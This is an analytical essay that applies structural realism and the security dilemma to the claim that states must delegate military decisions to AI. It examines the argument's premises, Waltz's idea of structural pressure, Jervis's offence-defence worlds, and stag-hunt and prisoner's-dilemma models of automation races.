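# Structural Realism, the Security Dilemma and the Claim That States Are Compelled to Automate

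## Anarchy, self-help and the argument that states must automate

Structural realism, also called neorealism, is a theory of international relations that explains broad patterns of state behaviour by anarchy and the distribution of power among states, more than by the character and ideals of particular governments. Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, set out the theory in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), and scholars have argued over it ever since. Some writers now apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence (AI). They argue that states will hand military and governmental decisions to machines whether or not they want to, because a state that holds back will fall behind its rivals and has nobody to protect it.

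Anarchy here is a technical term for the absence of any authority above states that could protect them from one another or enforce their agreements. It does not imply disorder, and states under anarchy trade, sign treaties and spend most of their time at peace.

In *Sister Camilla and the Anarchic Schoolyard* (2011), John Mearsheimer, a structural realist at the University of Chicago, gives an everyday example from his childhood. At his Catholic school in New York in the early 1950s, the bullies behaved when a fierce nun supervised recess, but she sometimes stayed indoors. On those days several boys were strong enough to hurt him, and he could not predict from one day to the next whether they would want to. He walked home imagining that he could fight like the heavyweight boxer Floyd Patterson. He writes that he had little taste for beating up other boys, but being the strongest seemed the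 best way to be safe.

The schoolyard without the nun represents anarchy, and the boy's situation in it represents self-help, the condition in which each state must provide for its own survival because no one else reliably will. Nobody orders him to become strong, and the other boys don't have to be cruel to frighten him. It is enough that they are strong and their moods are unpredictable. Mearsheimer's moral, that the safest course is to be the most powerful, belongs to offensive realism. Defensive realists accept the same picture of anarchy but think restraint usually serves a state better, because a boy who tries to dominate the yard gives all the others a reason to gang up on him. The comparison makes the position of states look slightly safer than it is, since the boy's recess ended and Sister Camilla was always nearby.

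Two other schools dispute what realists infer from anarchy. Constructivists hold that how states behave under anarchy depends on shared ideas about who they are and what they expect of one another. Liberal institutionalists hold that rules, monitoring and repeated dealings can make cooperation rational even without a world government.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from the realist premise that without a central authority "states prioritize their own strength to ensure their own security". (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang the founder of Scale AI.) They write that states compete out of necessity, not a desire for dominance. They argue that removing AI from the military would therefore endanger a country, so governments will in effect have to rely on automated defence. In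 their account, authority passes to machines "through a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves some time or money, rather than through a machine seizing power or a general handing it over.

### Owning AI, taking its advice and delegating to it

People who talk about "military AI" often conflate owning AI, using it for advice and delegating decisions to it. A state owns AI when it has built or bought a system. It uses AI for advice when the system produces a forecast, a list of targets or a draft plan and a person then decides what to do. It delegates when it lets an AI system make, or in effect settle, a decision that an official or commander used to make. The claim that states must automate is about delegation, but much of the news that seems to confirm it is about ownership. In autumn 2026, for example, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed an Autonomous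 Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported new guidance on it exactly two months later. Creating such a command probably means that the government intends to use autonomous weapons, but it doesn't show which decisions officers will delegate.

An army can own a drone capable of carrying out an entire mission by itself and still leave the decision to attack to a human operator. The American company Anduril makes such a drone, the Altius. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), Anduril marketed it with an operator who supervises and can step in, yet the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still had to make the final decision on whether to engage each target.

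It is harder to tell advice from delegation. If an officer has only a few seconds for each target the system proposes, and no other source of information about it, the system has made the decision even though the officer presses the button. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the speed of events could reduce human approval to a reflexive click of "accept, accept, accept". In July 2026, three members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill that would address this. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported that the bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source other than AI for the first five years after enactment.

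Military planners use the image of a loop to describe the human part in a decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, explains that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons classifies them by what the operator does in selecting and engaging targets, and hardly at all by how sophisticated the machine is. The directive covers only weapons and excludes cyber operations and unarmed platforms, so applying the same terms to office work is an analogy, though a fair one. In October 2026 the Pentagon launched a pilot programme that will use AI to manage how it classifies sensitive information, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). The office examples below are hypothetical and involve software of that general kind, not the pilot itself.

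In a **human-in-the-loop** system, a person must approve each action. For example, in June 2025 Ukraine sent small drones against airfields deep inside Russia. The drones could adjust their flight after losing the radio signal and detonate on their own, but operators selected the final targets on their screens. In an office, software may recommend classifying a report as secret, but the marking takes effect only when an official signs.

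A **human on the loop** can only watch and intervene. The Altius works this way if its users fly it as Anduril advertised. In an office, the software marks reports on its own while an official watches the queue and can reverse a marking that looks wrong.

When a **human is out of the loop**, no person takes part in the individual action. According to Just Security, Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a Russian drone of February 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator. In an office, the software marks and releases thousands of reports, and officials see only the monthly totals.

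People remain responsible for much even at the last of these levels, since they built the weapon and launched it. US policy does not prohibit weapons with a human out of the loop. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service interprets as broad involvement in how, when, where and why a weapon is used, without manual control of it. The capacity is not new. Israel's Harpy drone could detect and destroy radar emitters on its own from the early 1990s, so a state can delegate one narrow decision for decades while its officers keep the rest.

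The levels also describe the formal arrangement, and people can in effect delegate decisions to the machine at any of them. The officer who clicks "accept" all day is still formally in the loop. Laws can also be vague about human control. The July 2026 bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses. Because of the word "or", a supervisor who only watches seems to satisfy this requirement. The bill's sponsors exempted missile defence entirely.

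### The argument in six premises

Realist theory supplies the first three steps of the argument and the last. The fourth and fifth are claims about AI.

1. No authority protects states, so each must see to its own survival.
2. No state can be sure of the others' intentions, so each must match their capabilities.
3. Rivals defeat the states that fail to match them, or bring them into line.
4. Matching rivals in AI requires delegating decisions to it, not merely owning the technology.
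5. Delegating leaves a state safer than refusing.
6. No state or group of states can change these conditions.

Conclusion: states are compelled to automate, and no one compels them.

The conclusion is consistent, though it sounds contradictory, if the pressure comes from the relations between states, just as the boy's fear came from an unsupervised yard and not from anyone's command.

The first two premises each join a fact to an inference, and critics mostly accept the facts but dispute the inference. Few scholars think that a world government exists or that one government can read another's mind. Few think a government can know that "today's friend will not be tomorrow's enemy", as Waltz put it in an essay summarised in The Wilson Quarterly's *The Relevance of Realism*. *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (Rosato, 2026) defends a strong form of the inference, arguing that one great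 power's search for safety always threatens the others and that this almost invariably makes them compete. A constructivist would reply that France is uncertain about Belgium's intentions too, yet does not fear Belgium.

To "match" a rival means to acquire a capability because the rival has it or is expected to get it. The Congressional Research Service reports that American officials have said the United States "may be compelled" to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors choose to do so. This doesn't explain why any state would go first, because if every state delegates only after another has, none will start. A government could move first because it expects others to, but then much of the compulsion rests on forecasts, which can be wrong.

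Premise 3 makes matching rivals compulsory rather than merely prudent. If a theory says only that sensible states match their rivals, foolish or stubborn states may still decline to. They cannot keep declining if rivals conquer them or frighten them into changing course. Hendrycks and colleagues assume something like this when they write that a modern force without AI would be outmatched.

They support the fourth premise with a historical parallel. Britain introduced the first tanks in the First World War, but Germany adopted them systematically and eclipsed Britain in the Second. Because the German tanks had crews, the example shows only that an army must use the technology it has, not that it must let the technology make decisions. Speed is better support for the premise. AI systems can sort through battlefield information faster than officers can, and a commander who insists on checking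 everything gives up part of that advantage.

Premise 5 requires only that a state, given what its rivals are doing, be better off delegating than refusing. It can be true even if a world of automated armies is no safer than a world without them. Hendrycks and colleagues do not accept even this in every case. They fear a "flash war", in which a small machine error leads to destructive reprisals before any person can step in, and they want explicit human approval for the more severe or escalatory attacks. They think approving each lower-level engagement may matter less.

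Waltz's work supports the last premise. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he argued that even nuclear weapons had not changed the anarchic structure of international politics. Hendrycks and colleagues call mutual restraint on AI implausible because militaries want the hazardous capabilities that a moratorium would stop, and because without verification (means of checking that another state is keeping an agreement) each side would fear the other's secret work and carry on. Yet they propose that great powers deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Such threats would restrain the most ambitious AI projects but not the routine use of machines to pick targets. Still, writers who expect fear to hold states back from one use of AI cannot claim that states are helpless in general, so premise 6 needs a stronger defence than the weakness of voluntary pauses.

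The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion follows if all six premises are true, and every premise is necessary. If states had a reliable protector, a threatened state could call for help instead of arming. If governments could be confident of one another's intentions, they could leave a rival's new weapon unanswered. If states that fell behind survived unharmed, matching a rival would be one option among several. Without premise 4, a state could buy the best systems and still leave decisions to its officers. Without premise 5, concern for survival would become a reason to refuse automation. If states could change these conditions by agreement, they would be compelled only for as long as they failed to agree, which is closer to a choice.

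The weakest step in the argument is the move from competing to automating. Mearsheimer wrote in a 2026 article on great-power rivalry since 1800 that "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete" (quoted in India's World's *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*). Even if he is right, a state can compete with more shells, more allies or better-trained officers, and only premises 4 and 5 rule these out as substitutes for automation. The conclusion also applies only where those two premises hold. If delegation is necessary and safer in missile defence, but neither in nuclear launch nor in tax assessment, the argument implies that states must automate missile defence but not the other two.

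The weaker conclusion that states are under pressure to automate requires only that governments worry about their rivals, that falling behind does some harm, and that delegating some decisions looks likely to help. States that refuse need not be conquered. Premise 6 is also unnecessary, because a pressure that a treaty could lift still exists until the treaty is signed. A state can be under this kind of pressure without acting on it, as the young Mearsheimer was when he daydreamed about Floyd Patterson but, as far as his memo records, took no boxing lessons.

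If states are compelled to automate, governments with very different laws, leaders and public opinion should end up delegating much the same decisions to machines, and those that refuse should end up worse off or give way. If states are only under pressure to automate, their policies can differ for a long time. One government might delegate widely, another might automate only its missile defences, and a third might keep its officers in charge and accept the disadvantages.

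## What it means for a structure to compel a state

In *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz gave the most detailed account of how the arrangement of states can put pressure on all of them without any of them intending it. Over the next two decades, he repeatedly corrected readers who thought his account left states no freedom.

### Waltz's definition of structure

Waltz defines the structure of a political system by its ordering principle, the division of labour among its units, and the distribution of capabilities across them. The ordering principle is either hierarchy, in which some have the right to command and others the duty to obey, or anarchy, in which nobody has either. Inside a country, the courts, the police and the legislature divide the labour by doing different jobs. States under anarchy all tax, police and defend themselves, because none can safely leave a vital job to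 another. Since their tasks are so alike, Waltz drops the division of labour from the definition for as long as anarchy lasts. That leaves the distribution of capabilities, above all the number of great powers, of which there were two in the Cold War and several in the Europe of 1914.

Waltz deliberately leaves out everything else about a state, including its ideology, form of government and friendships, because he wants to explain why countries with very different governments so often end up doing similar things. Alexander Wendt, a leading constructivist, objects above all to leaving out friendship and enmity.

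By this definition, the arrival of military AI does not change the structure. In his 2000 essay, Waltz counted new weaponry as a change within the system, not a change of the system itself. AI would matter more if it created a new great power or ruined an old one, but Waltz was inconsistent about whether that would change the system. *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* treats a change in the number of great powers as a change of structure "and hence of system", whereas the 2000 essay lists it beside weaponry as a change within the system.

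### Competition and socialisation

Waltz writes that a structure rewards some behaviour and punishes other behaviour. Because a structure is not an agent, the rewards and punishments come from other states, each acting for its own reasons. Waltz describes two ways this happens.

Competition eliminates those who do badly. Firms that lose money close, and those that survive have habits that make money, whether or not their managers know why. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, traces this idea to mid-twentieth-century economists, who had found that managers could not make the calculations that standard theory expected of them. One of them, Stephen Enke, pointed out that nobody credits the houseflies inside a warm house on a cold night with great powers of analysis when equally clever flies are dying outside.

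Through socialisation, the states that survive come to conform. They copy what works, and they learn that other states make life difficult for those that ignore the usual practices. Waltz's example is the Bolsheviks. When Trotsky became foreign minister in 1917, he expected to issue a few revolutionary proclamations and then close the office. By 1922 no foreign army had overthrown the Soviet government, but it needed trade and partners. Lenin advised its delegates to the Genoa conference to avoid big words. They went in proper diplomatic dress and made a treaty with capitalist Germany while they were there. How often states actually copy their rivals has to be checked against the historical record.

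### Bank runs, Sunday trading and battleships

Waltz also uses the example of a bank run. Each depositor knows that the bank will stay solvent if few people withdraw their money and will fail if many do. A depositor who expects the others to withdraw theirs therefore does best to withdraw first. The bank then fails, although every depositor would have preferred it to survive.

The economist Alfred Kahn described a slower version of the same problem, the "tyranny of small decisions". If travellers drive whenever the weather is good, the railway gradually loses fares and closes, leaving them without a train when it snows. They repeatedly chose how to travel on a particular day, but nobody asked them whether the railway should close.

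This resembles the gradual handover to machines that Hendrycks and colleagues expect. But many of the small decisions in that handover would happen inside one government, where a minister can consider their combined effect and order a different course. Nobody has that authority over the travellers, or over states. If a defence ministry drifts into automation because each of its offices wants to save time, it has a management problem. The pressure to automate is structural in Waltz's sense only to the extent that it comes from rivals.

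In Waltz's example of Sunday trading, most shopkeepers may prefer a six-day week, but if some open on Sunday, the others may have to open too to keep their customers. They can all have the day off only if a law makes everyone close. Waltz concludes that the only remedy for a strong structural effect is a structural change. Appealing to the shopkeepers' better nature won't work, because one who closes alone loses trade and the rest stay open. Similarly, depositors have little reason to run on a bank once a government guarantees their savings. Both remedies come from an authority above the people involved, and states have no such authority above them.

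Winston Churchill faced the same pressure during the naval race between Britain and Germany. In 1909, as the cabinet minister for trade, he argued that four new battleships were enough. The Admiralty wanted six, and the cabinet eventually agreed to eight. Two years later he took charge of the navy and worked to keep it well ahead of Germany's. In 1912 he also proposed a "naval holiday", a year in which neither country would start any new battleships. Germany did not take up the offer, and Britain went on building. Churchill would not have offered to stop if he had wanted the ships for their own sake. But he had also changed jobs, and ministers tend to seek more money for their own departments, so the structure of Europe does not fully explain why he changed his position.

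### How far states can resist

Waltz denied that he was a determinist. In *Reflections on Theory of International Politics* (1986), he replied to his critics that structures "shape and shove", and that states may successfully resist the shoving. Bradshaw, in *Have Waltz's Critics Misunderstood His Theory of International Politics?*, disputes the common reading of Waltz as a structural determinist by quoting the sentence that follows "shape and shove", which is "They do not determine behaviours and outcomes". But Waltz's language wavered. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations, cites his description of an "all-but-inevitable movement from unipolarity to multipolarity", which sounds more deterministic.

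Waltz's most careful statement of what his theory can predict is in *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy* (1996), which compares great powers to the firms in a market with only a few large sellers. In a market with very many sellers, each firm must do what the market requires or close, so an economist can predict its behaviour precisely. When there are only a few large firms, each has some choice, and an economist can say useful things about them "but nothing for sure". Waltz thought his theory could explain what a particular state did only when outside pressure outweighed the state's internal disposition, which "seldom happens". Using structural realism to predict that every state will let AI choose targets, whatever its laws and politics, goes beyond what Waltz claimed for the theory.

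States that resist structural pressure may suffer for it. Waltz wrote that under anarchy, inattention or miscalculation often leads to bloodshed. He thought great powers had repeatedly acted foolishly, most obviously when they tried to dominate their regions and provoked coalitions that defeated them.

### Selection or rational choice

Waltz and Mearsheimer disagree about whether structural realism can allow for foolish states. Waltz assumes that states want to survive, but not that they pursue survival wisely. He relies on selection, through which states with sound policies tend to rise and others tend to decline. In *Reckless States and Realism*, Mearsheimer (2009) argues that allowing for foolish states undermines the rest of Waltz's theory. Waltz expected threatened states to join together against an aggressor, but if great powers are often foolish, there is little reason to expect them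 to do so in time. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States failed to contain Germany in the 1930s. Mearsheimer adds that recklessness spreads, because a sensible state with reckless neighbours has good reason to seek a large margin of power, and perhaps to attack first, which frightens the neighbours further.

Like some other realists, Mearsheimer assumes that great powers usually act rationally. In his view, they consider their surroundings and how rivals will respond, then choose the strategy that seems most likely to ensure their survival. They can still make bad mistakes because their information is imperfect and rivals have reason to mislead them.

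Bank runs and Sunday trading fit Mearsheimer's assumption that states are rational better than they fit Waltz's own assumption. A depositor joins a bank run because she anticipates what will happen, whereas Enke's houseflies had no understanding of their situation. Rendall observes that Waltz himself sometimes seemed to treat states as rational.

For automation, the two mechanisms need different evidence. If states come to automate through selection, governments need not understand AI. Some will delegate and prosper while others refuse and decline, until most surviving states delegate. This requires states to fail fairly often, and fairly soon after refusing. But Rendall notes that few states die. Many more have formed than disappeared, and the deaths cluster around the Franco-Prussian War and the two world wars. Luck and geography also affect which states survive. Rendall quotes the legal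 scholar John Setear, who asked whether Switzerland and Sweden had really conducted their foreign policies so much better than Belgium and Norway, which Germany overran in 1940.

Waltz replied that the fortunes of states rise and fall even when few of them die, and that the fittest are more likely to reach the top and stay there. Rendall calls this a good reply but points out that it changes the subject from survival to influence. States as different as Norway, Niger and North Korea manage to survive, but it is hard to survive as a great power.

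If structure compels states through rational choice, they can automate before any state has failed, because they foresee what would happen to them otherwise. Premise 3, that rivals defeat or discipline the states that fall behind, then affects policy more because governments fear this outcome than because it has happened. But governments must also be able to tell whether delegating decisions to machines would make them safer, with little experience of wars between automated forces to guide them. A rational government can get this wrong, and several watching one another could make the same mistake, which selection would correct only after the damage was done.

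### The burning house

Arnold Wolfers argued in *Discord and Collaboration* (1962) that outside pressure makes different people behave alike when the danger is severe, and that their differences reappear as it recedes. He imagined people of very different temperaments in a house on fire. Nearly all of them will run for the exits, and an observer can explain the rush without knowing anything about their characters. If the house is only overheated, one person opens a window, another complains, and a third doesn't notice.

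The image improves on the general claim that anarchy compels, because states are compelled only some of the time, although anarchy is constant. Waltz's own history illustrates this. In 1914, he writes, Germany had to follow if Austria-Hungary marched, since the collapse of its ally would have left it alone in the middle of Europe. In 1956 the United States refused to support Britain and France, its two main allies, when they attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal, and it put heavy financial pressure on one of them. There was no world government in either year, but the United States had much less to lose by refusing its allies than Germany did.

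In Wolfers's analogy, Ukraine in 2025 was in the burning house, while New Zealand was at most in a warm room. Even so, Ukrainian operators kept the final choice of targets in the drone raid on Russian airfields. The threat drove Ukraine to build such drones, but it did not settle every decision about how to use them. The analogy also assumes exits that everyone can recognise, whereas a frightened government may not know whether delegation will reduce the danger or add to it.

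### Three readings of "compelled"

Writers who say that a state is compelled to automate may mean that no other act is possible, that every other act would have unacceptable consequences, or only that automating is better for the state than the alternatives. The table matches each reading to what happens to a state that declines to automate.

| Meaning of "compelled" | It declines and survives | It declines and a rival conquers it | It declines and loses influence |
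|---|---|---|---|
| No other act is possible | False, since it declined | False, since it declined | False, since it declined |
| Every other act is unacceptably costly | Probably false, unless it was lucky | True if automating would have saved it | True only if the loss is intolerable or puts its survival at risk |
| Automating merely pays better | True if automating would have left it better off still | True if automating would have saved it | True if the influence was worth more than what it kept by declining |

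A state that refuses to give in to pressure shows that refusal was possible, even when it ends in disaster. In 416 BC the islanders of Melos chose, perhaps unwisely, to defy Athens, and the Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children. Rendall remarks that such cases are a problem for theories in which states rationally seek security. Waltz's theory can accommodate them, because he expected only that imprudent states would suffer.

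Few realists, if pressed, would defend the claim that states cannot do otherwise. Mearsheimer writes in his 2026 article that states have "no choice but to compete", but an older passage of his that Rendall quotes leaves them "little choice", which implies that they have some. Realists also give states advice, which would be pointless if states had no choice. Craig (2025), in *The normative problem of nuclear war*, argues that structural realists are supposed to reject advocacy as unscientific and pointless, but that neither Waltz nor Mearsheimer managed to do so on nuclear war. Anyone who urges a government to automate before its rivals do also assumes that it has a choice. Once states can do otherwise, there must be room, as ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, June 27, 2025 (On the Limits of Realism)* (2025) puts it, for "institutions, customs, morals, norms or simple mistakes".

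Unacceptable cost is harder to judge, because the outcome alone does not settle it. A state that ran a one-in-three risk of conquest and escaped may still have had no tolerable alternative to automating, and a state that fell might have fallen even with the best machines. Loss of influence is the most disputed case. Rendall notes that Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands all dropped out of great-power competition and survived while stronger states collapsed. On this evidence, the United States and China may have to automate if they want to stay at the top, while Sweden may not have to. But a government can give up the aim of staying at the top. Mearsheimer would answer that a great power has good reason to keep that aim, since a weaker state is a more tempting target. That may be right, but then the danger of attack makes the cost unacceptable, and the loss of rank matters only because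 it leads to that danger.

On the weakest reading of "compelled", a state is compelled to automate if it would do better by automating. This reading is the easiest to satisfy, but it supports the least. The American restaurant chain Chick-fil-A closes on Sundays and presumably loses sales by doing so, yet it is still one of the largest chains in the country. If it opened next Sunday, its managers could give a sensible commercial reason, but nobody would accept that they had been forced to open.

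A government that says "we had no choice" therefore needs to show that every alternative was unacceptably bad. A bank clerk who hands over money at gunpoint could have refused, but people excuse her because nobody could reasonably expect her to. A government can claim the same excuse only if the danger is grave and close, delegation is likely to avert it, and no milder measure would be enough. The excuse also covers only what the danger required, so a government that had to automate its missile defences cannot use that necessity to justify automating its courts. The excuse is weaker if the government helped create the danger, for instance by racing ahead with autonomous weapons and then pointing to the rivals who followed.

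## The security dilemma and how far it depends on belief

According to premise 2, no state can be sure of the others' intentions, so each must match their capabilities. Realists defend this inference with the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to become safer make others less safe. The others respond, and all may end up worse off. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in a 1950 article. He argued that groups with no authority above them gather power to escape the power of others. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, and the "vicious circle" continues because nobody ever feels entirely safe.

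The British historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same predicament in *History and Human Relations* (1951), but he blamed human fear and sinfulness more than anarchy. In his account, a statesman knows he means no harm, so he can't see why the other side should fear him. According to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), an article on Herz's thought, Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders and diplomats overcoming this mutual suspicion. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis was more hopeful. If the picture was so gloomy, he asked, "why are we not all dead?" He answered that the dilemma is severe under some conditions and mild under others.

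### How a spiral builds

Suppose that two nuclear-armed countries, A and B, both want to keep what they have, and neither wants a war.

1. A worries about a missile attack. It lets software decide when to fire its interceptors, because officers would be too slow.
2. B relies on its own missiles to deter A. If A can shoot them down, A could attack without fear of retaliation, and B can't be sure that it won't.
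3. B authorises its drones to attack A's radars without an operator's approval once fighting starts.
4. A's officials know that they only wanted a shield. They conclude that only an aggressor would object to one, and they take B's drones as proof.
5. A gives its own drones the same authority. Both countries now have less time to think in a crisis than they had at the start.

A's officials don't see that their own arms alarm B, so they don't see that B may be arming out of fear. Jervis calls these mistakes failures of empathy. He gives an example from a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth", which implied that any Soviet objection was evidence of guilt. Senator Tom Connally agreed, and compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which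 only burglars need fear.

Empathy with a rival's fears can also mislead a government. Jervis thought that British leaders in the 1930s, believing Germany was merely insecure, were so anxious not to provoke it that they misread Hitler, who wanted far more than the correction of a few grievances. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones for this reason. The usual advice for dealing with a greedy state is to build up strength and show resolve. An insecure state may respond to the same policy by arming further, so a government that misjudges its rival can make matters worse by being either firm or conciliatory.

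### Two games with numbers

Two simple games show how much of the pressure to automate depends on what governments believe about each other. In each game, two states, A and B, decide whether to delegate military decisions to AI or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The figures below are invented and represent how good each outcome is for each state, with A's figure first.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

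| | B holds back | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A delegates** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by delegating and 4 by holding back. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 0 by holding back. Delegating is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both delegate and each get 2 when they could have had 4. Trust doesn't help, because a government certain of its rival's restraint would still delegate to get 5 instead of 4. Repeated play can change this result, and so can a danger from automation that both sides share.

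A's payoff of 5 for delegating alone depends on what A wants. A state that wants to seize territory or bully its neighbour has an obvious reason to prefer being the only one with automated forces, but a state that only wants to be safe has less reason, unless it thinks, like the young Mearsheimer in the schoolyard, that being the strongest is the best way to be safe. If A gains little from being ahead, its payoff may be only 3.

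**Stag hunt**

| | B holds back | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A delegates** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they trap a stag together, but will lose it if one of them runs off after a rabbit. In this game, both governments prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, and government A's decision depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to government B holding back.

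- If A holds back, it can expect 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*.
- If A delegates, it can expect 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*.

Holding back has the higher expected payoff when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, that is, when *p*, the probability that the rival holds back, is above two thirds. A government that is 75 per cent confident that its rival will hold back expects 3 from restraint and 2.75 from delegation, so it holds back. At 60 per cent, the figures are 2.4 and 2.6, so it delegates, even though it would prefer that neither side did.

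The threshold depends on how badly a state fares if it holds back alone, and Jervis thought fear of this outcome drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A needs to be only 50 per cent confident if holding back alone is worth 1 instead of 0, but almost 90 per cent confident if it is worth −6. A state that can survive a mistake can also wait to see what its rival does before responding. When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, they disagreed about whether the United States could survive such a mistake. Opponents thought the country was far enough ahead to be safe even if the Soviet Union built one first, whereas supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain".

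Governments also have to guess which game their rival is playing. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, notes that scholars usually model the security dilemma with at least one state unsure whether the other would rather exploit it than cooperate. Suppose A has the stag hunt's payoffs but thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B has those of the prisoner's dilemma. A then sees at most a 60 per cent chance that B will hold back, so A delegates, even if B is as peaceful as A. If A puts the chance of prisoner's dilemma payoffs at 20 per cent, both can hold back, but only if each also expects the other to trust it.

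This kind of distrust can provoke the behavior that each state fears. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find little sign in China's public conduct that it is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They warn that China may feel compelled to start if Americans keep saying the two countries are in a race. They are writing about AI development, but a government deciding whether to delegate could reason the same way.

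Neither game supports premise 2 as it stands. In the prisoner's dilemma, uncertainty about intentions makes no difference, because a state would delegate even if it knew what its rival was going to do. In the stag hunt, uncertainty matters, but it leads a state to delegate only when its confidence falls below the threshold. The premise moves from "no state can be sure" to "each must match", but a state that is 75 per cent confident is also unsure, and being unsure doesn't by itself put a state below the threshold.

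A government can also persuade itself to match a rival by overlooking an option. Jervis quotes a British army memo of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. He concluded that Britain should build, since even if both countries wasted their money, Britain would be no worse off than before. He never considered that neither country might build one.

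### Offence, defence and four possible worlds

Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends largely on two variables. One is the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, given technology and geography. This balance has two parts. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces, which mainly affects arms races. The second is whether a state with a given set of forces does better to strike first or wait, which matters most in a crisis.

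Distinguishability is whether others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones by looking at them. Diplomats at the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent much of their time trying to draw this distinction. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga thought it was hopeless, because whether a weapon was offensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Jervis accepted that there was no clean line but thought some cases were clear. A fort can't occupy a neighbouring country. Russia's railways had a broader gauge than its neighbours', which made it harder to supply any army crossing the border in either direction. Mobile weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them to cover its troops.

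Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds.

| | Attacking is easier | Defending is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Others can't tell offensive from defensive preparations** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first. | The dilemma remains, but peaceful states can usually all be reasonably secure. |
| **Others can tell them apart** | There is no dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get some warning of an attack. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms, and aggressors reveal themselves by buying them. |

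Jervis thought that most periods of history resembled the top right of the table, and that Europe before 1914 came closest to the top left. Europe was there partly because its leaders mistakenly believed that the next war would be short and that whoever attacked first would win. Trenches and machine guns actually gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. He argued that if the leaders had understood their weapons, they would have been in the doubly stable world and would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. Beliefs about weapons can therefore create pressure even when governments judge each other's intentions correctly.

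A moderate offensive advantage may do more harm than a very large one. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when offence has a moderate one, because they then have to arm heavily to deter each other and the wars they do fight are large. When offence has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper.

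### Where military AI fits

Outsiders can see a good deal of military hardware but rarely what its software does. Satellite photographs of drones on an airfield, for example, don't show whether an operator has to approve each strike. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted as easily as planes and missiles, and that measurements of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments may therefore disagree about which of them is stronger.

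An update can also change a system's purpose without changing its appearance. If an army uses armed drones to shoot down other drones over its own cities, new software might let them search for ground targets across the border. Jervis's test of mobility still helps here, since no update can let a gun set in concrete advance into another country. But a long-range drone is physically suited to both tasks, and software alone may determine which it can do.

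Delegation is even harder to observe, because the same drone can fly with or without a person approving its targets. A government can build such drones, require officers to approve the targets, and plan to drop that requirement if its rival does so first. It gives up little by waiting, unless the first hour of a war decides the outcome. But its rival can't see this restraint and knows that it could end overnight. In the stag hunt, A's estimate of *p* then depends more on what A thinks of B's character than on anything A can check.

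It is less clear whether AI makes attacking easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI built for defence may also speed up the development of offensive capabilities, and may shift the balance unpredictably. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is useful to ask which side has the advantage, because people use "advantage" to refer to costs, damage, difficulty and several other things. It recommends working to favour defence regardless of the current balance.

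In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how the balance changes when both sides invest more. One of their models concerns "zero days", software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. In the simplest version, each side finds flaws at random, and a flaw is useless to the attacker if the defender finds it too. The attacker's expected number of zero days is therefore the number of flaws it finds multiplied by the share that the defender misses.

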